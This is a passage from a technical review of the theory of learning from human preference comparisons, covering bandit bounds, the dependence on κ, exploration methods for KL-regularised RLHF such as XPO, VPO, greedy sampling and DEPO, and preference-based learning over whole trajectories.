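The proof separates warm-up rounds from the rest. In a warm-up round, the confidence set still allows an error of more than 1 in the reward difference between some pair of responses to the prompt. In every other round, the response that the final policy would choose is at most 1 worse than the best one. The slope for these two responses is therefore at least 0.197, so the proof can multiply the pair's uncertainty by the slope while losing only a constant factor.

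The selection rule maximises this slope-weighted uncertainty, and H sums the same weights, so the elliptic potential lemma applies to H directly. Li and colleagues sum unweighted uncertainties, so they must first convert from H to V, which introduces a factor of √κ.

The second term comes from the warm-up rounds. There are at most about d²e^{6B} of them, and the learner can lose only a bounded amount in each. These rounds are treated separately only in the analysis. The learner follows the same rule throughout and needs no separate exploration phase.

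The second term can be very large because e^{6B} is 403 for B = 1 and 3.3 million for B = 2.5. This is roughly κ³, since κ is roughly e^{2B} here. For 50 features and pairs of responses, ignoring constants, the new bound falls below the older one, d√(κ/T), only after about 72 million rounds for B = 1 and about 200 trillion for B = 2.5. Although κ no longer affects the rate at which the gap eventually shrinks, the older bound is still smaller for realistic budgets.

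One step of the proof needs repair. It treats the difference between the final policy's average loss and its loss on the T observed prompts as a sum of martingale differences, but the final policy depends on all of those prompts. A standard uniform bound over linear policies would fix this and add a term of order √(d/T), up to logarithms, which is no larger than the leading term if K is at most d.

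### From two responses to eight

Raising the number of responses per query from two to eight cuts the leading term in half, so reaching a given gap takes a quarter as many queries. Earlier guarantees did not improve with longer rankings. The bound by Zhu and colleagues, as Lee and colleagues restate it, grows with K².

Fewer queries do not necessarily mean less work for raters. The bound's leading term depends only on the product KT, the total number of responses shown. It is therefore the same for 10,000 pairs as for 2,500 rankings of eight, and raters read 20,000 responses either way. Ranking also takes more judgement, because sorting eight responses by comparing two at a time can take at least 16 comparisons, or 40,000 across the 2,500 rankings.

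Ranking probably saves more than the bound suggests. When responses are equally good, a choice among m of them carries information proportional to 1 − 1/m. A ranking of eight is a series of such choices, which together carry 10.6 times as much information as one pairwise comparison. About 950 rankings would then replace 10,000 pairs, and raters would read 7,600 responses instead of 20,000.

The confidence bound for rank-breaking treats the pairs taken from a ranking as independent, but they are not. If eight responses are equally good, the number of wins for any one of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, which gives a variance of 5.25, compared with 1.75 for seven independent coin flips. The squared error is therefore about three times what independence implies, and this factor grows in proportion to K + 1. For large K it would cancel the gain that the rank-breaking theorem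 gives to longer rankings, unless someone finds a finer argument. The estimate itself is still good, since in this example rank-breaking needs only about 13% more rankings than the full Plackett–Luce likelihood for the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for the successive-choice method, which does not have this problem, but the warm-up term in that bound is larger by a factor of K⁴.

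In simulations with five features and 100 candidate responses, Lee and colleagues found that the gap fell as K rose from 2 to 10. With rank-breaking and sets of five, the gap after 200 rounds was 0.02, compared with 0.07 when the learner picked the five at random. This simulation kept rewards between −1 and 1, and therefore κ below 10, so it tests the value of rankings and of the selection rule but provides little evidence about large κ.

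They also ran 20,000 rounds on two datasets of real prompts and answers, using 2,048 features from a small Gemma model and a reward model in place of the rater. Larger sets helped here too. At K = 3, their rule left a smaller gap than random selection on both datasets (0.22 against 0.29 and 0.17 against 0.21, on a rescaled measure).

### The same question for regret

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* removes κ from the leading term of the regret, measured in reward and averaged over both responses. Its setting is a fixed set of options without changing prompts. The learner, called GINOP, chooses both options together, by maximising

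f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′)

where f̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward and ω is the largest disagreement, among all reward functions in the confidence set, about the difference between x and x′. An option paired with itself gets no bonus. GINOP refits on all past comparisons in every round, so it is not a one-pass method.

The theorem covers general classes of reward functions. Its bound depends on two measures of the size of the class. One is the logarithm of its covering number, N, which counts how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the class. The other is a new version of the eluder dimension, D, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each one can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order

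√(T D log N) + κ D² log N

For linear rewards, D and log N are both of order d, so the bound becomes d√T + κd³. For rewards from a kernel class, a standard family of smooth functions, the kernel's maximum information gain bounds D. D does not introduce κ into the leading term in either case.

The leading term contains 1/σ′ at the best possible choice. In a logistic bandit that learns from clicks, the slope σ′ can be tiny there. If the best item gets a click 99.3% of the time, 1/σ′ is 150, and regret measured in reward grows as d√(150T). *On the Complexity* reports that known lower-bound techniques confirm this dependence, so Li and colleagues' belief is right for clicks. With comparisons, however, the best possible choice is the best response compared with itself, so raters are split evenly and 1/σ′ is 4.

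The theorem becomes informative only after many rounds. In the linear experiment, which used ten features, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms over 2,000 rounds. The theorem does not explain that result, because κd³ alone is at least 4,000 there, before any constants.

A similar bound holds for the deployment rule of Li and colleagues, with no change to the algorithm. Lee and colleagues point out that their warm-up argument carries over to regret. The losses of the two responses in a round add up to at most 3β‖z‖_{H⁻¹}. When β‖z‖_{H⁻¹} is below ⅓, their rewards differ by less than 1, so the answer is informative. By the elliptic potential lemma, β‖z‖_{H⁻¹} can exceed ⅓ in only about κd² rounds. For fixed B and L, the regret is then of order d√T + κd², up to logarithms, instead of d√(κT). With 50 features and κ = 150, the new bound is smaller after roughly half a million rounds.

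This doesn't work for the active rule, which may go on requesting lopsided pairs however small the uncertainties become.

### Lower bounds

A lower bound is a limit that no algorithm can beat on every problem. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at least of order d/(K√T) in the worst case. *On the Complexity* cites a lower bound of order d√T on regret with linear rewards, from a 2024 paper on Thompson sampling by a different group whose first author is also named Li. *On the Complexity* also lists earlier algorithms by Saha (2021) and by Bengs and colleagues (2022), which both have regret of order κd√T.

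The table leaves out logarithms and treats B and L as constants except in the exponential term. Rows are comparable only if they use the same measure, and even those rows differ in who picks the prompts.

| Source | Setting | Measure | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learner picks prompt and pair | Gap | d√(κ/T) | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Random prompts, learner picks K responses to rank | Gap | d/√(KT) + d²e^{6B}/T | d/(K√T) |
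| Li and colleagues | Users supply prompts, learner picks pair | Regret, average of pair | d√(κT) | – |
| *On the Complexity* | Fixed options, learner picks pair | Regret, average of pair | d√T + κd³ | d√T (cited) |

The two lower bounds agree for pairwise comparisons. An algorithm with low regret also yields a policy with a small gap, so a worst-case gap of at least d/√T implies a regret of at least order d√T.

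Lee and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as matching, but they differ by a factor of √K, or 2.8 for eight responses. The upper bound probably has the right dependence on K. A ranking consists of K − 1 successive choices, and when feature vectors have length at most 1, each choice can add only a limited amount of information. The total information therefore grows no faster than K, which suggests a suboptimality gap of order d/√(KT).

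Neither lower bound contains κ. In the construction of Lee and colleagues, θ* has length d/(K√(8T)). With 50 features, pairwise comparisons and a million rounds, that length is about 0.009, so every comparison is almost a coin flip. The hard cases for finding a good policy are thus ones where all rewards are nearly equal, whereas κ is large when rewards differ widely. These bounds do not settle how much of the κ in the lower-order terms is necessary.

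### Finding the better response and measuring the difference

With a single prompt and two responses, a learner can ask raters to compare the responses n times and keep the one that wins more often. The table gives the number of comparisons the learner needs for two separate goals.

| True reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | To pick the better response with 95% probability | To measure the difference with a standard error of 0.1 |
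|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | about 400 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | about 15,000 |

Raising the reward difference from 0.1 to 5 means that measuring it takes 38 times as many comparisons, which is the effect that κ describes. However, choosing the better response then takes about a thousand times fewer comparisons.

When two options differ in reward by 5, choosing the worse one loses 5 in reward, but the probability of doing so after one comparison is only 0.7%, so the expected loss is 0.033. After three comparisons, the expected loss is below 0.001. When the difference is 0.1, the expected loss after three comparisons is still 0.046, barely less than the 0.05 expected from guessing.

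With n comparisons, the expected loss is largest, at about 0.34/√n, when the true reward difference is about 1.5/√n. For 100 comparisons, that is a loss of 0.034 at a difference of 0.15. When the difference is smaller, a mistake loses less reward, and when it is larger, the learner rarely makes one. As n grows, the worst case moves towards evenly matched responses, for which 1/σ′ is close to 4.

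## Guarantees for methods that refit on all past data

After n comparisons of two responses, a learner that has to commit to one of them can lose about 0.34/√n on average. Language models do not commit in this way. They give many responses some probability, and the KL-regularised objective keeps those probabilities close to a reference model's:

J(π) = E[ r(x, a) − τ log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) ]

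The average runs over prompts x and the responses a that π gives. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy π_ref, and τ sets how heavily it counts. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its odds against any other response by e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02.

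Unless stated otherwise, regret now means the sum of J(π*) − J(πₜ) over all rounds. It counts only the shortfall of the learner's policy πₜ, even if the second response in a pair comes from another source.

### Why the loss becomes quadratic

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 50%. If the true reward difference is Δ, the best policy picks the first response with probability σ(Δ/τ). A learner that estimates the difference as Δ + e picks it with probability σ((Δ + e)/τ). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that the loss is exactly τ times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the best one. For small e, this is about

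σ′(Δ/τ) e²/(2τ)

and it never exceeds e²/(8τ). With Δ = τ = 1, an error of 0.1 costs 0.00095 and an error of 0.2 costs 0.0037, about four times as much. The best policy is at a smooth maximum of J, where small changes in probability have almost no effect. Without the penalty, the best policy gives one response all the probability, and an error that reverses the order costs the whole of Δ.

For evenly matched responses, e² averages about 4/n after n comparisons, so the expected loss is at most about 1/(2τn). Summing 1/n over T rounds gives log T, while summing 1/√n gives 2√T.

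| Comparisons of the pair | No penalty, worst case: 0.68√T | τ = 1: log T/(2τ) | τ = 0.01: log T/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68 | 4.6 | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 680 | 6.9 | 690 |
| 100,000,000 | 6,800 | 9.2 | 920 |

At a τ like InstructGPT's, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only after about a million comparisons of a single pair.

The logarithmic rate is consistent with the √T lower bounds because it measures regret against a different target, the regularised optimum. That optimum gives the worse response some probability by design, and the regret does not count the reward this loses. In this example, the randomness lowers reward by up to 0.28τ per round. A developer who wants a gap of ε in plain reward therefore has to make τ proportional to ε, and a requirement of order 1/(τε) comparisons becomes order 1/ε².

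*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the general version, adapted from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. The loss is at most 1/τ times the squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over responses from a policy that is optimal for some reward between the estimated and the true one. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, so only errors in the reward differences between responses matter, and comparisons can reduce these errors.

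### Optimism through a bonus

Solving the closed form for the reward gives r(x, a) = τ log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + τ log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to fit the policy to the raters' answers without a separate reward model. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, adds the rater's answer to the data and refits the policy.

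*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proves that online DPO can fail with only two responses. If the reference policy gives the better response a tiny probability, online DPO may never sample it. With constant probability, the gap stays at least 1/8 for the first ½e^(1/(8τ)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at τ = 0.01.

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It then refits the policy on all past comparisons by minimising

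DPO loss + α Σ log π(a′ᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the reference responses drawn so far. To see why this encourages exploration, substitute the closed form. Apart from a fixed part, log π(a′ | x) is then (r(x, a′) − τ log Z(x))/τ, and τ log Z(x) is the highest regularised value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Among rewards that fit the answers about equally well, the bonus therefore favours the one under which the best policy gains most over the reference responses. If that reward is correct, the policy does well. If it is wrong, the next comparisons tend to reveal the error.

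The guarantee for XPO allows general reward functions, as long as the policy class contains the optimal policy. It depends on coverability, the smallest C for which a single distribution μ satisfies

π(a | x) ≤ C μ(a | x)

for every policy in the class, every prompt and every response. A model might be able to write a million responses to a prompt, but if every policy in the class chooses among the same ten, C is at most 10. The learner does not need to know μ, and the reference policy can be very different from it. With rewards between 0 and 1, taking μ = π_ref shows that C is at most e^(1/τ) for policies of the closed form, though it can be much smaller.

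Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), by Cen and colleagues (2025), draws both responses from the current policy and fits a reward instead of a policy. In each round it chooses the reward that maximises the log-likelihood of all past answers plus α times a bonus. The bonus is the highest regularised value any policy could reach under that reward, minus the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. Without that subtraction, the learner could increase the bonus by adding a constant to every reward. Xie and colleagues point out that VPO's regret bound covers only linear rewards and, unlike theirs, grows exponentially with 1/τ. According to Li and Yan, the regret of both methods grows as √T rather than logarithmically.

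### How a bonus can misdirect exploration

Li and Yan construct a problem in which VPO explores the wrong responses. Responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy picks A more than half the time. With probability 4/9, neither response in the first round is A, so the feedback gives no information about A. The learner maximises its bonus with a reward estimate that gives A 0 and gives B or C the largest permitted reward, r_max. Its next policy picks A with probability below e^(−r_max/τ), so it almost certainly draws B and C again.

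With probability at least 0.16, the gap stays at ½ or more for ½e^(r_max/τ) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds if r_max = 10τ. VPO favours B and C because their rewards relative to A are uncertain, but comparing B with C cannot reduce that uncertainty.

XPO avoids this difficulty by drawing the second response from the reference policy. Li and Yan show that this fails when the reference policy is bad. In their second problem, responses A, B and C have rewards r_max, r_max − 2 and 0, and the reference policy picks A and B with probability 1/M each and C otherwise. Both A and B beat C almost every time, so the learner cannot tell from the comparisons which of them is better. With probability at least 1/64, the gap is at least 0.01 for the first M or ½e^(r_max) rounds, whichever is smaller. The figure of 0.01 is cautious, because the learner splits its probability evenly between A and B, which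 makes the gap nearly 1 when τ is small. The same difficulty arises with a log that compares two good responses only with a bad one.

Their remedy is to update the calibration policy during learning. The learner compares a response from its previous policy with one from its current policy and measures the bonus relative to the current policy, so the policies used for comparison improve along with the learner. The regret is of order T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)), which is T^(2/3) at τ = 1 and close to √T at τ = 0.01, and it depends only polynomially on r_max and the number of responses. The theorem assumes that the reference policy roughly agrees with human preferences, meaning that it never gives a response vastly more probability than a clearly better one.

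Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding exponential constants requires a slower rate in T. Their result covers only a fixed set of responses with no prompts, and at τ = 0 the bound already contains the square of the number of responses. A language model can write so many different responses that a bound polynomial in their number is also too large to be useful.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, raise a different objection, that a bonus with no calibration can have no effect on the policy. The bonus they consider is the highest regularised value under r, which is τ log Z averaged over prompts. When they express the reward through the policy, as DPO does, the bonus becomes the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over reference responses. This average is always 1, so the bonus is zero.

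The proof is correct for that formula, but VPO as Li and Yan describe it subtracts the calibration term, and XPO's bonus keeps a term for the reference responses. Li, Oh and Li accept that the implemented versions encourage exploration. They object to VPO because its implementation uses rejected responses in place of the calibration policy, which the theory does not justify.

They propose that any bonus should encourage a response less as its probability under past policies rises. In practice, they use the reference policy in place of the past policies. One bonus that meets this condition is the average of −π(a | x) over reference responses. They prove that a family of bonuses meets the condition, but they do not derive a regret bound from it. XPO's bonus belongs to this family and still fails on Li and Yan's second problem, so meeting the condition is not enough for efficient exploration,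 which also depends on the choice of opponent.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues remove the bonus. Their learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the reward by maximum likelihood on all past comparisons, and then switches to the closed-form policy for that reward. The reward functions can take any form, but the theorem assumes a finite number N of candidates, one of which is correct, and rewards between 0 and 1.

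This works because the penalty forces the policy to explore. Every policy of the closed form gives each response between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its reference probability, so the learner keeps sampling every response that the best policy uses. If the learner instead always chose the response with the highest estimated reward, it could stop sampling some of these responses.

To bound the regret, they need to limit how often a comparison can be surprising. For two candidate rewards r₁ and r₂, let D be the amount by which they disagree about the reward difference of a pair. The uncertainty of a new pair is

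U = max over r₁, r₂ of |D(new pair)| / √(λ + Σ D(past pair)²)

U is large if two candidate reward functions agree on all the past pairs but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T pairs. For linear rewards, U is at most ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}, so the elliptic potential lemma bounds the eluder dimension by order d log T.

Writing D_E for the eluder dimension, the proof gives

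regret ≤ (4/τ) e^(2/τ + 1) D_E log(NT/δ)

The theorem shows only a factor of e^(1/τ), which understates the exponent. The proof also divides by the logistic slope once where it should divide by its square, so the constant should be about five times larger. Neither correction changes how the regret grows with T. For linear rewards, D_E and log N are both of order d log T, and the regret grows as d²(log T)².

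The factor in front of D_E is 80 at τ = 1, 5 × 10¹⁰ at τ = 0.1 and 8 × 10⁸⁹ at τ = 0.01. The regret in a single round is at most 2, so at τ = 0.1 the bound is uninformative for hundreds of billions of rounds, even with an eluder dimension of 1.

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether this dependence on τ is fundamental. A small example shows that greedy sampling cannot avoid it entirely. Suppose a common response has reward 0 and a rare one has reward 1 and reference probability q = e^(−1/(2τ)). The best policy nearly always picks the rare response and reaches a value of about ½. Until the learner draws the rare response, it compares the common one with itself, so all candidate rewards fit the feedback equally well. If the fit happens to give the rare response a reward of 0, the policy stays at the reference policy and loses about ½ per round. This lasts about 1/(2q) rounds on average,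 or 36 billion at τ = 0.02. The learner could break ties in favour of higher rewards, but that would be a form of optimism.

Zhao and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret with an optimistic bonus in 2025. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy bound has an additional exponential factor, and they present the reduced computation as the benefit. In their simulation with six responses, five-dimensional vectors and τ = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than two optimistic versions. It also converged at τ = ½ and τ = ⅓, but none of these values is close to the small τ at which the example above becomes a problem.

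The same argument applies to a fixed log of comparisons. If the log covers the reference policy's responses, reaching a gap of ε with the greedy policy takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. The constant again contains e^(2/τ).

### When regret stops growing

Kang keeps the greedy method but defines regret differently. Temperature-zero regret counts only the loss from the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The learner still draws both responses from its randomised policy when collecting data, so this regret does not measure what users lose during data collection.

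Consider two responses again, and suppose their rewards differ by 1. The learner compares them once per round and ranks the one with more wins first. After n comparisons, the ranking is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.107n). Summed over all n, these probabilities total less than 9, so the expected regret stays below 9 however long the learner runs. If the rewards differ by 0.1, the bound is about 80. The bound grows as 8/Δ, where Δ is the difference in rewards, so no constant covers every problem unless the rewards are a minimum distance apart.

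Kang's theorem gives bounded expected regret for general reward functions. It requires every reward in the candidate class to place its best response at least Δ_min above all others, for almost every prompt. The class must also be compact, and the learner must find the exact maximum likelihood fit within it.

Imposing the requirement on every candidate reward is much stronger than imposing it only on the true reward. If a reward that ranks response A first changes gradually into one that ranks response B first, some reward in between must have a tie. A class without ties must therefore consist of disconnected groups of rewards, and the rewards within each group agree about the best response to almost every prompt. The learner only has to find the right group, and its chance of choosing a wrong one falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

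The usual linear class, with every θ of length at most B, does not qualify because it contains θ = 0, which gives all responses the same reward. Kang notes that the class fitted in the paper's simulation fails for this reason, although the true reward there has a margin of 0.27. Cumulative regret still levelled off after roughly 100 of the 200 rounds, which suggests that a margin for the true reward may be enough in practice.

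The regret bound contains a factor of e^(8R/τ), where R is the largest absolute reward after centring. At R = 1 and τ = 0.1, this factor is about 5.5 × 10³⁴. The factor is this large because the proof has to cover sampling policies that give informative responses far less probability than the reference policy does.

### A bonus computed from past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, whose bonus includes an explicit measure of which pairs the data already cover, unlike the bonuses in XPO and VPO. DEPO calculates the radius ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} of each pair from the past feature differences and adds it to the estimated reward difference inside a logistic function. The bonus is the average of this function over responses from the policy. In each round, the learner compares a response from its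 current policy with one from a sampler, which is a periodically refreshed copy of the policy. It then refits the policy on all comparisons, using the DPO loss and the bonus together.

The theorem assumes linear rewards and a finite set of N candidates. It bounds preference regret, which counts how much less often the learner's response beats the sampler's than the best policy's response would. With feature differences of length at most 1, the bound is of order

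√T log N + e^(O(B)) d√T

up to logarithms. There is no logarithmic rate here, because the regret is not KL-regularised. The exponential factor comes from a confidence radius that uses the worst-case slope.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also give a data-dependent bound, intended to be smaller when the comparisons are diverse, but it can improve on the previous bound only in logarithmic factors. It assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of E[zzᵀ] is at least γ in each round, and it replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ². Because feature differences have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of E[zzᵀ] sum to at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

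The implemented bonus is also weaker than the one in the theorem. To avoid extra sampling, the learner evaluates it on stored pairs, where the radius does not depend on the policy. The radius therefore matters only through the slope of the logistic function. At the default setting, it changes that slope by at most about 2% for a typical pair. Where the function's argument is positive, a larger radius weakens the push towards the response.

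### Could a one-pass update replace the refit?

All the methods with a regret theorem refit on all past comparisons in every round. The last column of the table shows what their proofs use from that fit.

| Method | Rewards in the theorem | Responses compared | What the learner refits | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | General | Current policy and reference | Policy | Exact minimiser of loss and bonus |
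| VPO (Cen and colleagues) | Linear | Both from current policy | Reward | Exact maximiser of likelihood and bonus |
| Moving calibration (Li and Yan) | Any, without prompts | Previous and current policy | Reward | Exact maximiser of likelihood and bonus |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | General, finite class | Current policy and reference | Reward | A bound on the error |
| Greedy, top response only (Kang) | General, with a margin | Both from current policy | Reward | Exact minimiser of the loss |
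| DEPO (Zhang, Tang and colleagues) | Linear, finite class | Current policy and sampler | Policy | Exact fit for one term, confidence radius for the other |

Li and Yan's proof shows why an exact fit can be essential. It starts from the inequality that the fitted reward's likelihood plus bonus is at least as large as the true reward's. This inequality is the source of the optimism, and the rest of the proof depends on it. The one-pass estimate θₜ of Li, Qian and colleagues does not maximise that sum, but it is guaranteed to stay within βₜ of θ* in the Hₜ norm.

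Greedy sampling can use that guarantee directly. Wu and colleagues need the exact fit only to show that the squared errors on past pairs have a small sum. From there on, they use only the resulting bound on the error for a new pair. With linear rewards, the one-pass confidence set provides such a bound, and the loss in round t is at most

(1/τ) e^(4BL/τ) βₜ² E‖z‖²_{Hₜ⁻¹}

where z is the feature difference between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The exponent is larger than before because linear rewards range from −BL to BL. By the elliptic potential lemma, and a standard inequality that relates average pairs to the pairs actually drawn, the squared norms add up to order κd. Since βₜ² is of order d, the total regret is of order

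(1/τ) e^(4BL/τ) κd²

up to powers of log T. A one-pass learner can therefore replace the refit in greedy sampling and keep a regret that grows only polylogarithmically.

An optimistic learner could also switch to one-pass updates if its rewards are linear and it adds its bonus explicitly, as in the optimistic baseline that Wu and colleagues simulate. That bonus is a multiple of the feature vector's distance from the reference policy's average, measured in the inverse covariance norm, so computing it requires a confidence set but not an exact fit. DEPO already updates its inverse matrix in one pass with the Sherman–Morrison formula, but it still needs all the data to refit its policy.

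Kang's proof does not carry over, but with linear rewards a different argument bounds the temperature-zero regret. Suppose that pairs from the reference policy cover every direction of the feature space. The KL penalty keeps every response's probability above a fixed fraction of its reference probability, so H grows in proportion to t in every direction, while βₜ grows only logarithmically. Eventually the error in every reward difference falls below the true reward's margin Δ. From then on, the top-ranked response is always the best one, and with probability at least 1 − δ the regret stops growing. This argument requires a margin only for the true reward, so the linear class may contain θ = 0. The time until the regret stops growing is still exponential in 1/τ.

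These substitutions all depend on linear rewards with fixed features, because a d × d matrix can replace the old comparisons only in that case. Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues allow general reward functions. Two such functions can differ on past pairs in ways that no d × d matrix records, so the learner has to keep the comparisons to distinguish them.

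## Preferences over whole sequences of actions

The bandit model does not suit an agent that books a trip online. Each page it opens determines what it can do next, and the customer may judge only the finished booking. Theorists describe such tasks as a Markov decision process. The learner starts in a state s₁ and takes an action a₁, which leads to a new state s₂ with a probability that depends on s₁ and a₁. After H steps it has produced a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H). (Here H is the number of steps, while Hₜ is still the local Hessian matrix.) In each round the learner runs two trajectories, and the rater compares them as wholes:

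P(y = 1 | τ, τ′) = σ( r(τ) − r(τ′) ), where r(τ) = Σₕ rₕ(sₕ, aₕ)

A policy is now a rule for choosing an action in every state, and its value is the average total reward it earns. The learner may not know the transition probabilities, so it must visit states to learn where actions lead. It also learns about rewards only through noisy comparisons of total rewards, and cannot see how much each step contributed.

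Longer trajectories can also make comparisons more predictable. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H. The curvature constant κ is then about e^H, which is roughly 150 for five steps, 22,000 for ten and 485 million for twenty. Some papers instead scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps κ near 5. But this changes the assumption about raters, who would then prefer the best trajectory to the worst at most 73% of the time.

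### Which step earned the reward

Suppose an agent answers a question in two steps. It first looks a fact up or guesses it, then writes a short or a long answer. Here are two different reward functions for this task:

| Step | Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | Guess | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Short answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Long answer | 0.5 | 0 |

Under both A and B, looking the fact up and answering briefly earns a total reward of 1.5, guessing and answering at length earns 0.5, and the two mixed trajectories earn 1 each. Every comparison therefore has the same outcome probabilities under both functions, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of comparison data. This does not affect the choice of policy, because a policy's value depends only on total rewards.

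A more harmful ambiguity arises when the learner has tried too few combinations. Suppose raters have only compared "look up, short" with "guess, long", and prefer the former 73% of the time. Looking up might be worth 1 and brevity nothing, or the reverse. These explanations imply opposite preferences between "look up, long" and "guess, short", so the learner has to run those trajectories to find out which is right. With H steps and two choices at each, there are 2^H trajectories, but if the rewards add up across steps, only H differences are unknown, and comparing H suitable kinds of pairs can be enough to estimate them.

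Without such structure, credit assignment can require too many trajectories to be practical. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives one score for each whole trajectory. It presents a problem with two steps, known transitions and d features in which the learner needs a number of trajectories exponential in d. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² trajectories would be enough.

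A gap like this can arise when rewards cancel. Suppose the first reward rises as the learner's action vector gets closer to a hidden direction, and the second step subtracts the same amount unless the vector is within 60 degrees of that direction. A learner that sees the first reward can follow it toward the hidden direction, but one that sees only totals gets the same total for almost every action. With 100 features, only about one direction in 20 million is close enough to give a different total.

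Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the case where rewards add up across steps and the learner has a fixed log with one noisy score per trajectory. The learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, a factor of H more than with a reward for every step. A rough calculation gives the same rate. A total score can have noise of order H, so n trajectories determine the effect of one step to within about H/√n. The errors of H steps add up to H²/√n, which falls to ε when n is about H⁴/ε². Their matching lower bound holds even with deterministic transitions and two actions, so the difficulty does not come from learning the transitions. The same rate applies to comparisons, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. If rewards don't add up and a trajectory succeeds only when every step is right, the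 learner may need about 2^H trajectories, or about a million for H = 20.

### Why the size of a reward matters again

In a bandit problem, the learner only has to put responses in the right order, which is why κ can disappear from the leading term. When transitions are random, ordering trajectories correctly is not enough. Suppose three trajectories have total rewards of 0, 5 and 10.2. One action always leads to the middle trajectory, and another leads to the top or the bottom one with equal probability. The second action has an expected total of 5.1, so it is better by 0.1.

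The learner will know the order of the three trajectories after a few comparisons, but it cannot decide whether to gamble from the order alone. It must also learn that the upper difference exceeds the lower one by 0.2. Estimating this with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 67,000 comparisons, because the better trajectory in each pair nearly always wins. If no trajectories have intermediate totals, choosing pairs more cleverly cannot help, and the leading term can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

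Noise in the raters' answers is necessary here. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if raters always choose the better trajectory, the best policy can be impossible to identify. In the example, perfect raters would give the same answers if the top total were 9, but the gamble would then be a mistake.

The learner also cannot just keep whichever policy wins more often, because that policy may have a lower average reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that earns 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. Its average reward is ten times that of a policy that always earns 0.01, but with perfect raters it loses 90% of comparisons between the two. The same problem can occur when raters' choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. A policy that earns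 5 with probability 30% and otherwise nothing averages 1.5, but it wins only 48% of comparisons with a policy that always earns 1.

Xu and colleagues therefore assume that, from any state, the policy with the higher value wins by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. The Bradley–Terry model implies this for deterministic policies when transitions are deterministic, but not when transitions are random.

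### Methods that avoid the credit problem

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues, the first with a finite-time guarantee for this setting, works backwards from the last step. At each state it compares trajectories that begin with different actions and then follow the policy already chosen for the later steps, so any systematic difference must come from the first action. The drawback is that raters have to judge partial trajectories that start from the same state. To reach a state it needs to test, the learner assigns an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

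With S states, A actions, H steps and values between 0 and 1, on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons are enough, and the lower bound is SA/ε². For 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is 4 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second version uses more comparisons, HS²A/ε² or 40 million, to reduce the number of steps in the environment. However, the step counts of both versions include a term S⁴AH³/ε, which is 4 trillion here and outweighs the saving unless ε is below about 1/S. In simulations on small problems, a four-by-four grid and random processes with 20 states, the algorithm found better policies than two earlier methods.

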